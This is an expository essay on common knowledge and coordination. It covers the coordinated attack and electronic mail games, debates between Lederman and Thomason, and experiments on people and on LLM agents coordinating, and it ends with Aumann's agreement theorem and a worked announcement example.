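The generals' problem looks like a paradox because three claims about it are all plausible but can't all be true:

- Rational generals attack only if they commonly believe that both will attack.
- Messages that may get lost never give them that common belief.
- Once several messages have arrived, it can be rational to attack.

To defend the third claim, Lederman imagines generals who exchange seventeen messages, stay on their hills and then have to explain themselves to the Queen. "Rational" here means only that an action makes sense. In experiments, many people choose the equivalent of attacking after a few messages. People who arrange to meet by text message are often in much the same position, since the last text may not have arrived. It would be odd to say that they should all stay at home, which is a reason to doubt a theory on which everyone who attacks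 in the experiments is confused.

One could instead reject the second claim and say that five or six messages do produce common belief. Lederman accepts that some people may attack because they haven't thought through the details. But a general could work out exactly which level of knowledge is missing and still attack, reasoning that "any sensible person would attack" after receiving three messages. That reasoning seems fine and doesn't rely on common belief, so Lederman rejects the first claim, that rational generals need common belief to attack together.

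### What the first claim assumes

The first claim follows from Lederman's Theorem 2.1, which has three premises. In A and B's terms, they are:

1. Each agent switches only if it believes that the other will switch. Lederman calls this rationality.
2. An agent that switches believes that it is switching.
3. A and B commonly believe the first two premises.

According to the theorem, if both agents switch, they commonly believe that both are switching. To see why, suppose both switch. The first two premises imply that each believes that both are switching. Each also believes that those premises are true of the other agent, so each believes that the other believes that both are switching. The third premise allows the same step at every further level.

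Halpern and Moses's Proposition 4 has a similar conclusion but assumes a protocol under which no general ever attacks alone. Lederman points out that generals who are still deciding whether to attack have no such assurance, which is why the decision is hard. His argument therefore doesn't affect Proposition 4. If A and B must never switch alone in any possible run, they need common knowledge whether or not they are rational.

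His Proposition 3.1 weakens one premise of Theorem 2.1. The agents are still rational, but they have only mutual belief in their rationality to some finite depth, rather than common belief. The conclusion no longer follows, however large that depth is.

### Switching without common belief

Lederman proves this with a row of six possible situations. As before, each label names the agent that can't tell the two neighbouring situations apart:

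(1) both switch —B— (2) both switch —A— (3) both switch —B— (4) both switch —A— (5) only A switches —B— (6) neither switches

In situation 4, A is irrational in Lederman's sense, because it switches even though, for all it knows, the situation is 5 and B is staying. In situation 3, both agents are rational, because both switch in every situation that either considers possible. But B considers situation 4 possible, so B doesn't believe that A is rational. In situation 2, each agent believes that both are rational, and in situation 1, each also believes that the other believes this.

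In situation 1, A and B both switch, and both are rational. They have mutual belief of depth 2 that they are rational and of depth 3 that they are switching. They don't have common belief that they are switching, because the row leads to situations where B stays. Adding more situations in the middle of the row moves A's irrational act further away, so their mutual belief in rationality can have any finite depth.

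In the row for lost messages, both agents had to switch at one end, which forced them to switch all the way to the other end. Here the forced switching stops at situation 5, because A is willing to switch alone.

Lederman illustrates this with two generals who have never met. Each thinks the other may be a fanatic who would attack no matter what happened to his soldiers, and that the other may think the same of him. Each then sends and receives one message saying "I will attack only if I believe that you will". They now have mutual belief of depth 2 in each other's rationality. In some versions of the story they can rationally attack, which they couldn't do if they commonly believed that they were rational.

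A critic can restore the problem by stipulating that the generals do commonly believe this. Lederman replies that attacking is then no longer intuitively reasonable, because the intuition was about what generals could sensibly do, and most generals don't have such beliefs about each other. This is a good reply for people, but it is less convincing for software, because a designer could create the stipulated case by giving A and B the same payoff-maximising program and telling both that they share it.

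### How much doubt the electronic mail game requires

Lederman solves the electronic mail game in a similar way. In his version, an agent who switches alone loses 2, so an agent needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will switch before switching itself, and one message in ten gets lost. Each agent may be one of two types, which differ in when they switch and what they believe about the other agent.

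One type of A switches after sending a single message and getting no reply, which is irrational because it expects to lose 0.58 on average. One type of B assigns a 60% probability to A being this type. After acknowledging one message and hearing nothing more, this B is 79% confident that A will switch, so it switches too, expecting to gain 0.37. The remaining type of each agent switches after sending two messages. Two such agents coordinate even though each is rational and certain that the other is.

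However, the doubt has to be quite large. Suppose that an agent loses 9 by switching alone, as A and B do, and that 1% of messages get lost. By the same arithmetic, B must be at least 80% confident that A is the type that switches without waiting for a reply before B will switch. The kind of doubt also matters, because B has even more reason to stay if it suspects that A is irrationally timid. Lederman has shown that rational agents can coordinate without common knowledge, but agents with doubts about each other may still fail to coordinate.

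The irrational type of A behaves just like a program that has committed in advance to switching whenever the database is ready. Morris and Shin showed that such a commitment would restore coordination. B only needs to be able to count on A to switch, whether A does so out of recklessness or because it is following its instructions.

### Whether people can take common belief for granted

In *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, Thomason (2021) thinks common belief is much easier to acquire than Lederman supposes. On his account, the beliefs that people act on are suppositions they adopt for a particular decision, and riskier decisions call for higher standards. For example, he normally believes that his accountant receives his emails. When he realises that a lost email could mean a missed deadline and a large fine, he stops believing this and asks for an acknowledgement.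 If he then learns that the deadline has been extended, he believes it again, though he has no new evidence about the email.

Groups can form common suppositions by default in the same way. Each member assumes that the others share his suppositions unless something suggests otherwise, such as a sign that someone didn't hear. This one rule covers every level of suppositions about what others suppose, so nobody has to check each level separately.

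Thomason also denies that attacking becomes sensible after several messages. He complains that Lederman ignores the stakes. If defeat would be catastrophic and victory only moderately good, the generals should do nothing. If defeat would be a minor inconvenience and victory a triumph, they should attack without sending any messages. For stakes between these extremes, Thomason argues that if attacking makes no sense before the first message, it never will, because after any number of messages a general has no more reason than before to expect the other to attack. People who attack anyway are like a driver at a busy junction on a dark night who keeps checking both ways and finally pulls out because he is tired of waiting.

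Thomason is right about the stakes, as the 80% figure for A and B shows. But if most people attack after three messages, a general who knows this has a reason to expect an attack then, even if the habit began with impatience. In Lederman's models, one agent's rashness likewise makes another's decision rational. Thomason's common suppositions also don't help much in the hard cases, because a supposition that disappears when the stakes rise will tend to disappear when an agent that switches alone would lose the most.

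### Whether anyone ever has common knowledge

Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017) suggests that people never have common knowledge, even of what they are both looking at. In its sailboat example, two contestants, Roman and Columba, can both see that a 300 cm mast is taller than 100 cm but don't have common knowledge of it.

As far as each of them knows, the mast may look slightly shorter to the other, and these differences add up as each considers what the other thinks possible, and so on. Lederman bases the size of each step on perception research, supposing that people are 80% accurate at judging which of two objects is taller when the heights differ by 3%. With steps of 3%, the height falls below 100 cm after 37 steps, so they don't have mutual knowledge of depth 38 that the mast is over 100 cm.

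For all Roman knows, he looks slightly greyer and lumpier to Columba than he really is. Enough of these small steps in colour and shape lead to a possibility in which he looks like a rock to her and, for all she knows, is one. Since rocks don't know anything, at that depth Roman and Columba lack mutual knowledge that Roman knows anything, so they can't have common knowledge of any fact.

Lederman says this doesn't prove that people never have common knowledge, because the argument requires ideal reasoners with public information about the size of their perceptual errors. Thomason objects that similar reasoning about a single person would show that a mast that looks 300 cm tall also looks any other height, which is a familiar paradox about vagueness. But he also discusses a version, suggested by a referee, that doesn't involve vagueness. Two people receive consecutive whole numbers above 1,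 say 2 and 3, and each sees only their own. The person with 3 can't rule out that the other has 4, someone with 4 couldn't rule out 5, and so on. So for any number, however large, the two people lack common belief that both their numbers are below it. The reasoning is therefore valid, but it remains open whether human perception fits its premises.

Roman should still press his button. According to Lederman, he only needs to know that Columba will press hers, and he can know this from experience, because people usually do their part when an arrangement is obviously best for everyone. He doesn't have to think about what she knows about his knowledge.

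Lederman is also sceptical of common p-belief as a replacement. He notes that the theorems supporting it assume the players are commonly certain of other things, such as the structure of the payoffs and each other's rationality. This objection is fair for people, but software designers can partly meet it by fixing the payoffs and the program in every possible run. The sailboat game also requires a confidence of only one in eleven. Roman is much more confident than this that the mast looks nearly as tall to Columba as it does to him, so at this threshold the chain of steps never starts.

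### What people do in experiments

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested how people respond to different depths of knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, the participant is a baker who can make hot dog buns, which is worthwhile only if the butcher makes hot dogs. The butcher does so only when the price is high enough. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, gives these results:

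| How the baker learned the price | Share who made buns |
|---|---|
| A messenger told the baker but not the butcher | about 10% |
| A messenger told both, and the baker knew this, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew | just under half |
| The same, but the butcher also knew that the baker knew | just under half |
| A loudspeaker announced it to everyone | about 90% |

One more level of knowledge made little difference to how often bakers tried to coordinate, while the loudspeaker nearly doubled the rate. Public information clearly helps, but almost half of the bakers tried to coordinate without it, so they didn't treat common knowledge as a requirement. Whether that was wise depends on the payoffs. For A and B, even the 90% rate with the loudspeaker would be only just enough to justify trying.

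Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, found a much smaller effect. They put 345 students in groups of fifteen, and each student chose repeatedly between a safe payoff of 20 or 50 and a risky one. The risky choice paid Y, which was between 10 and 90, but only if enough of the group chose it. In most sessions, enough meant nine people when Y was 44 and five when Y was 60. In some sessions everyone saw Y. In others each student saw only a private number within 10 of Y. This created a chain of possibilities like the one for the mast, so Y couldn't become common knowledge.

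Nearly all the students chose the risky option above some cut-off. In most sessions with a safe payoff of 20, groups began to succeed when Y was about 40 if everyone saw Y, and about 44 if they had private numbers. Across all sessions, public information lowered the cut-off by 2.45, which made a successful joint choice about 3 percentage points more likely. It also made success more predictable. A single value of Y separated success from failure in 24 of 26 cases with public information, but in only 9 of 24 with private numbers. Their later paper, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), also reports only small differences in behaviour.

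This experiment shows that a group can coordinate well without common knowledge of the payoffs, but it doesn't contradict the theory. With private numbers, the theory predicts that rational players will all use the same cut-off, about 42 in these sessions. The students also got results after every round, so they could learn from experience what others would do, as Lederman suggests people do in everyday life.

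Neither experiment shows that anyone reasoned about an endless hierarchy. Lederman notes that people may simply respond to information being public, in the ordinary sense of the word. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) accept a similar point in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, although they hold that coordination requires common knowledge. A public event might prompt people to coordinate directly, much as corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without any beliefs about each other.

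In one study of nested beliefs by De Freitas and colleagues, 57 participants watched cartoons in which two security guards, Edward and Sally, both see someone spill coffee in a library. The researchers then showed participants a statement with 18 levels of nested knowledge, about what Sally knows that Edward knows and so on. Nobody could follow the statement, so participants only had to choose between commentators who disagreed about whether Edward had reason to believe it. When the guards saw the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants said he did. When each guard watched from a hidden spot, 17.5% still said so, although neither guard knew that the other had seen anything.

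People seem to grasp that a public event justifies beliefs of any depth, without working through the levels. But they also make mistakes about much shallower beliefs. Two of the three researchers miscounted the levels while designing the study, and the third caught the error. The participants were judging characters in a cartoon and had no decision to coordinate themselves, so the study can't show whether they would have needed such beliefs to act.

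### Agents that reason further than people

Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people failed to reason through more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the electronic mail game, this limitation helps them. Each further message adds to the number of steps it takes to work out that one should stay:

| Which agent is waiting | Steps needed to rule out switching |
|---|---|
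| A, having sent nothing | 1 |
| B, having sent nothing | 2 |
| A, after one message | 3 |
| B, after one message | 4 |
| A, after n messages | 2n + 1 |

If A can reason through only three steps, it finds a reason to stay after one message but not after two. With a hundred steps, it still finds a reason to stay after 49 messages. An agent that can follow a proof by induction can conclude at once that it should stay however many messages arrive.

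Lederman points to models of limited reasoning, including work by the economist Terri Kneeland (2016), which predict people's choices better than models that assume common knowledge of rationality. But in *Bounded Reasoning*, Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016) distinguish people who stop reasoning because they can't think through further levels from people who can but don't believe that their opponent is rational, believes others to be rational, and so on. Someone in the second group could understand Rubinstein's proof and still switch, because they doubt that their partner will act on it.

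This distinction matters for LLM agents because training a model to reason further removes only the first limit. If A can follow the whole proof but is confident that B will switch on receiving a message, A should switch. If A and B are copies of one model, and each expects the other to follow the proof and act on it, both will stay. Thomason says he doesn't find Rubinstein's result counterintuitive when he imagines the players as utility-optimising computer programs. Such programs would be right to stay, given what they believe about each other, but both would get 0 when they could have had 1.

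Testing how many nested beliefs a model can track would therefore not be enough to predict whether two LLM agents will coordinate. Researchers would learn more by having the agents play the electronic mail game while varying the number of messages and what each agent learns about its partner. An agent that switches when its partner is a simple script, but stays when its partner is a copy of itself, would be able to reason well enough to coordinate and would lack only the confidence to do so.

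## What agents share before they exchange any message

When messages can get lost, the only common knowledge A and B have is what they would have had without any messages. Their chances of coordinating therefore depend heavily on what they share at the start. Two copies of one model seem to share nearly everything, but their similarity helps less than one might expect, and in some tasks it makes coordination harder.

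### Convention, precedent and salience

Lewis's 1969 theory explains how people can coordinate without making an agreement. On his account, a convention is a regularity that each person follows because they expect the others to follow it. Given that expectation, nobody wants to depart from it alone. The expectation usually comes from precedent. In the convention of driving on the right, for example, people expect others to keep right because everybody knows they did so yesterday.

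However, a precedent can fit more than one rule. Suppose A and B have upgraded their service together three times, always at midnight on a Sunday, and the next upgrade is ready on a Tuesday. A may conclude that the rule is to upgrade at the next midnight, while B may conclude that it is to upgrade on the next Sunday.

Lewis's analysis has a condition that excludes such cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the basis of common knowledge, meaning the shared situation that gives rise to it, must indicate the same conclusion to everyone. To "indicate" a conclusion is to give someone a reason to believe it. This is weaker than logically implying it, so two people can see the same basis and draw different conclusions. The agents must therefore also know that they share "rationality, inductive standards and background information". Without that knowledge, A cannot infer that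 B has drawn the same conclusion from the three Sundays.

If there is no precedent, people can often coordinate on whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each tries to think of a meeting place so obvious that the other is sure to think of it too. If both love coffee, and both know this, they may meet at the coffee bar. Such a salient option is called a focal point. Like a precedent, it works only if it leads both people to the same choice.

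### The same weights

If an operator only ever pairs copies of one model, then A and B are copies in every possible run, so they have common knowledge that they are. They don't have it if, in even one possible run, the operator has upgraded only B and A's context looks the same. A can't rule out such a run from B's messages, because another model could have written them. A can rule it out from a line in its prompt saying that B is a copy only if nobody would ever put that line there falsely.

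This is a smaller problem for agents that need only 90% confidence. Suppose the operator pairs copies with each other 99% of the time and both agents know this. Whenever they are copies, each is 99% confident that they are, so the fact that they are copies is common 0.99-belief.

A bigger problem is that A still has to work out what a copy will do, and being copies helps only if the model is consistent. If the model switches in only 70% of such situations, A should be 70% confident that B will switch, which is too low.

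In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent models are. Zero-shot coordination means coordinating without having communicated or trained together. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 jointly and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, or give up 5 to remove the wall. Either player can also stop the game for a small payoff.

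If the players shared a convention such as "light on means cat", they would score 10 every time. Removing the wall guarantees 5 without any convention. If Alice has confidence q that Bob will read the light as she intends, and he guesses, the expected score from using the light is 20q − 10. She therefore needs to be at least 75% confident for the light to do as well as removing the wall.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, so it could coordinate with itself. But GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was "dog". The researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical instance, and coordination got worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time. Now it did so about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. This is possibly because each instance sees only one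 animal, and "light on" seems a natural way to indicate either animal. Learning that their partners were copies made the models more willing to rely on a convention, even when they had no shared one.

The researchers also had five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2) write programs to play the game. This allowed a direct comparison of different degrees of sharing:

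| What the two players shared | Average score |
|---|---|
| One program that specified both parts | 9.75 |
| One model, which wrote a program for each player separately | 2.41 |
| Neither program nor model | −0.51 |

The results behind the middle figure varied widely by model. Programs that Gemini 3 Pro wrote separately always matched, while those from Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5, though each model contributed only six programs. An operator who wants copies to follow the same plan would do better to give them the plan than to rely on each copy to come up with it.

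Newer models are not reliably better. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of cases and Grok 4.5 in 49%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 11%. Knowing that a partner is a copy can also either raise or lower a model's contributions to a group. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. Most models told they were playing themselves contributed less if their prompt stressed the collective good, and more if it stressed self-interest.

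### The same training data

Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so the same options may stand out to them. In another game used by Hayler and colleagues, the first player must signal whether a card is a 1 or a 2 by choosing action A or C. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because nearly all of them used A for 1 and C for 2. A safe choice that needed no convention would have earned only 8.

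The same habit fails in the game with the light. Some models put "cat" before "dog" alphabetically and paired it with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes before *Katze*, the word for cat.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Its main results are for Llama 3, Qwen 2 and gpt-oss models from 2024 and 2025. When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. This suggests that the models agree largely because they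 have similar habits, whereas people adjust their answers when they have a reason to match.

More reasoning didn't help. The model gpt-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better and raised their performance to human level or above.

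Shared training data could support common knowledge only if, in every possible run, the partner had learned from text that made the same option stand out. Neither agent can check this, and further training or a prompt in another language could change which option stands out. Shared training data is more useful as evidence of how likely a partner is to make a certain choice.

### Shared instructions, published standards and clocks

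Prompts can also state explicitly that both agents have received the same text. If both prompts include the sentence "A and B have both received this text", and that sentence is true in every run in which either agent reads it, the text is common knowledge between them. This has the same circular structure as Harman's photograph of two people looking at that photograph. The text is not common knowledge if an operator might edit one prompt, software might drop the text from an agent's context to save space, or an attacker might insert the sentence into A's prompt alone.

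A published standard can do the same for agents with different owners. If a network admits only agents that follow the standard, its members have common knowledge that they all follow it, much as licensed drivers do with red lights. Publication alone isn't enough, because B may have read the standard during training but not follow it, or it may follow an older version.

Researchers who study zero-shot coordination look for standards that developers could adopt before knowing which tasks their agents will face. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the usual assumption that developers can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for the actions. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. One lever is worth 0.9 points and the others are worth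 1. Agents trained with copies of themselves settle on one of the 1-point levers, but they fail completely with agents from another training run, which have settled on a different one. The proposed algorithm, other-play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary differences between equivalent levers. Agents trained with it all choose the 0.9-point lever because it is the only one they can single out.

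Hayler and colleagues wrote a similar rule in plain language, instructing an agent to reject any action that relies on a convention if an equivalent convention could replace it. With this rule in their prompts, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 with every partner in the game with the light. The rule doesn't have to be common knowledge for this to work, because once Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal whether or not he has read the rule.

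The rule makes agents too cautious in other tasks. In a ten-round version of the game, instances of GPT-5.2 averaged about 83 when they could develop a convention as they played. With the rule, they removed the wall every time and scored 50.

A synchronised clock makes the time common knowledge, so agents with a built-in appointment can act together. But an LLM agent usually reads the time as text, which is out of date by the time the model has finished reasoning. The operator can avoid this by having software hold both agents' actions until the appointed moment. Because both agents see the same time, they can't use the clock alone to choose different actions. They also need something that differs between them, as in the rule "A acts in even minutes and B in odd ones".

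### Two agents and two disks

Suppose agents A and B each need a disk for a backup, and two disks, X and Y, are free. Both backups succeed if the agents choose different disks, and both fail otherwise. The agents are copies with identical prompts, so each chooses X with the same probability p. They choose different disks with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Probability that each chooses X | They choose different disks | They choose the same disk |
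|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agents always make the same choice, they always fail. More common knowledge wouldn't help, since A and B could have common knowledge of their weights, their prompts and the whole problem and still both choose X. They need some difference between them that leads them to choose differently.

One remedy is to choose at random. If each agent flips a fair coin, the agents succeed half the time, and if they can see a collision and try again, the chance that they are still colliding after ten attempts is about one in a thousand. But the table also shows that randomness is harmful when the task is to choose the same disk. Assigned roles avoid this trade-off. Under the rule "A takes X and B takes Y", the agents succeed on the first attempt, provided each knows which agent it is and both know the rule.

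*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) proves that two agents choosing independently from the same distribution over K targets pick different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K. In an experiment in the paper, two instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to collect eight balls in ten steps, and an agent could take a ball only if the other didn't choose it at the same time. Without random sampling, the pair never finished, even when one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". The labels made the agents different but didn't determine who should take which ball.

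Yuan and colleagues then compared several kinds of instruction, with random sampling turned on. They tested each kind on 150 episodes of tasks like this one and on 150 in which both agents had to choose the same target.

| Instruction to each agent | Success when they must divide the targets | Success when they must choose the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% |
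| Predict the other agent and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| Work out a plan for the whole team, then do your own part | 99.3% | 100% |

The rule against arbitrary conventions works poorly here because the agents have to settle on a division of eight similar balls, and any division is arbitrary. Predicting the other agent is also of limited use, since the predictions were over 90% accurate when the agents had to choose the same target but only about 30% accurate when they had to divide the targets.

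Some recent models use differences between instances without being told how. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having copies of each play one-round games without communication. Each copy was told only that the other players ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. When the players had to choose different actions, several open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Copies that drew their actions from the same distribution couldn't score that high, so GPT-5.6 Luna probably used the fact that one instance was Player 1 and the other Player 2.

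Agents can also solve a coordination problem after repeated failures. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged agents in a ring and asked each to choose one of two colours, avoiding its neighbours' colours. If all the agents start with the same colour and follow the same simple rule, they keep changing together for ever. Agents running OpenAI's o3 learned to wait a turn before changing. In a smaller test, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the lowest ID number should change colour and the others should keep theirs.

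### Five philosophers and five forks

A classic problem from the 1960s involves the same difficulty with more agents. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, they reach a deadlock, in which everyone holds one fork and waits forever for another.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave each philosopher's part to an instance of the same model. At each step an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put its forks down or wait. An episode also counted as a deadlock if the agents hadn't all eaten enough after 30 steps. The agents either chose simultaneously or took turns, with 20 or 30 episodes for each entry:

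| Model | Deadlock, choosing simultaneously | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

When agents chose simultaneously, every model did worse than random choice, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. Taking turns solved the problem for most models because each agent could see what the previous one had done. Claude Opus 4.5 still often ran out of time and failed because it used about 36% of its actions to wait.

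Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to reduce deadlock in Gemini 2.5 Flash by having the agents exchange messages before each action. One round hardly helped, leaving deadlock at 87%, but three rounds reduced it to zero. The difficulty differed from the two generals problem because no messages were lost. In a single round, all five agents announce their intentions before seeing anyone else's. With more rounds they can respond to each other and settle on different actions, although the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

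A paragraph in the prompt worked just as well without any messages. Deadlock fell to zero when the prompt told agents to vary their timing at random, and also when it told even-numbered philosophers to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. Under that second rule, some neighbours reach for the same fork first, so one of them gets no fork and the circle of waiting agents can't form. Even a general instruction to think about what the others would do cut the rate to 5%. These remedies were tested on only one model, but the results match what the theory of concurrent computing would predict.

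### Groups that guess towards a number

People often take on different roles without discussing it. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of models with human groups from an earlier experiment. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much.

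The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025. Games ended after 15 rounds if nobody had won. The ranges below cover groups whose agents all used the same model, with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

| Players and feedback | Average rounds, people | Average rounds, models |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3, size of error | 4.3 | 5.0–11.3 |
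| 2–3, direction only | 9.3 | 6.7–9.0 |
| 4–7, size of error | 8.7 | 8.1–15.0 |
| 4–7, direction only | 10.8 | 7.6–12.5 |
| 10–17, size of error | 11.1 | 11.6–15.0 |
| 10–17, direction only | 12.9 | 12.4–14.6 |

In small groups, models did better than people when players learned only the direction of the error. Learning how large the error was helped people in groups of every size but often slowed the models. Suppose three players learn that their total is 30 too high. If each subtracts 30, the total becomes 60 too low. They need to subtract 10 each, or have one player subtract 30 while the others stay put. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error at each step, while the models corrected about 139% and so tended to overshoot. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes the same swings in groups of ten Llama 3.1 8B agents, and most of those groups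 never reached the target.

Some people dealt with the problem by keeping the same number for a whole game. When the feedback included the size of the error, 4% of players did this in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large ones. Fewer players were then adjusting, which reduced the risk of everyone correcting the same error. No model kept the same number for a whole game in any condition.

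## When agents with common knowledge of their opinions must agree

Suppose A and B are copies of one model that have read different logs. A gives the new database a 70% chance of passing its next test, and B gives it 90%. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if ideal reasoners start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for an event, those current probabilities must be equal. Such reasoners couldn't tell each other these figures and agree to differ, as A and B could.

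The theorem has three premises:

1. The agents have a common prior, so both started from the same probabilities.
2. Each agent is Bayesian, which means that its current probability is the one the prior gives after it rules out everything that conflicts with its information.
3. The agents have common knowledge of both current probabilities.

Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that the common prior also covers what evidence B might have come across, so A doesn't need to know which logs B read.

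### Why the probabilities must be equal

Each agent's information divides the possible states of the world into groups called cells. The agent knows which cell the true state is in but can't tell the states within that cell apart. Let C be the smallest set of states that contains the true state and doesn't split any cell of agent A or agent B. A fact is common knowledge between A and B when it is true in every state in C.

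If A and B have common knowledge that A's probability for the event is a, then A's probability must be a in each of its cells inside C. For example, if a is 0.4 and C consists of three of A's cells, with prior probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the event accounts for 40% of each cell. That comes to 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.24, which is 40% of C's prior probability of 0.6. The event accounts for a fraction a of C however A's cells divide it.

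B's cells divide C differently, but by the same reasoning the event accounts for a fraction b of C. Since both agents use the same prior, there is only one such fraction, so a = b.

If A and B had different priors, they could assign the event different probabilities given C. Without common knowledge, A could assign the event probability a in its actual cell and a different probability in another cell of C, so the average over C would not have to be a.

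### Nine states and four announcements

Aumann's theorem describes agents who already have common knowledge of their probabilities. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis described how agents can reach that common knowledge. The agents take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each updates on what the other has announced.

Suppose there are nine equally likely states, and the event is that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1. Both agents know how the cells are arranged:

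| A's cells | A's probability | B's cells | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/2 |
| {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | {5, 6, 7, 8} | 0 |
| {7, 8, 9} | 0 | {9} | 0 |

A goes first.

| Announcement | States it rules out | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | A would have announced 0 | 1 to 6 |
| B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | B would have announced 0 | 1 to 4 |
| A: 1/3 | 4 | A would have been certain of 4 and announced 1 | 1 to 3 |
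| B: 1/3 | none | – | 1 to 3 |

A's second announcement repeats its first but still moves B from 1/2 to 1/3. In state 4, A would at first have been unable to tell 4 from 5 and 6. B's announcement would have ruled out 5 and 6, so A would have changed its answer to 1. Since A didn't change its answer, B can rule out state 4.

Before either agent announced anything, each already knew the other's probability, and they still disagreed. A knew that the state was 1, 2 or 3, and B's probability is 1/2 in all of them. B knew that the state was 1, 2, 3 or 4, and A's probability is 1/3 in all of them. But B didn't know that A knew B's probability, because B thought the state might be 4. In that state, A would have thought it might be 5 or 6, where B's probability is 0. Like the father's remark to the muddy children, each of the first two announcements told the listener something it already knew and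 made it common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses note that no finite depth of mutual knowledge is enough to guarantee agreement.

The process has to end because the agents can rule out only finitely many states. But they can't assume it has ended just because their numbers are close. Aaronson points out that for any number of rounds, there are cases where the agents nearly agree throughout those rounds and then disagree sharply in the next one.

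### When agreement leaves evidence unused

If A and B had pooled their information at the start, they would have known that the state was 1, 2 or 3 and assigned the event a probability of 1/3. Their announcements led to the same probability, but announcements don't always do as well as pooling. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample in which A and B each have a random binary digit and estimate the probability that the digits match. Both announce 1/2. These probabilities are immediately common knowledge, and no further announcement will change them. Yet if either agent sent its digit to the other, the recipient would know whether they match.

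Collina and colleagues identify a condition that excludes such cases. Whenever some rule that uses both agents' information predicts better than a constant guess, some rule that uses only one agent's information must also do at least slightly better than a constant guess. The two digits fail this condition because neither digit alone improves the prediction. When the condition holds, agents who predict well enough can match the best rule in a chosen class that uses all the information, even if they exchange only their predictions. For ideal Bayesians with a common prior, the agreed prediction is always at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses both agents' information. With the digits, that formula always gives 1/2, so this guarantees nothing better than a constant guess.

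*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who announce the action they think best instead of a probability. The reward they secure by agreeing falls exponentially with the number of bits the problem requires them to exchange. The paper also shows that conditions like the one above hold only in problems that a constant number of bits could solve. So where sharing opinions is sure to bring out the evidence, the agents could also have brought it out with a short direct exchange, if they knew which bits to send.

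### What uncertain timing changes

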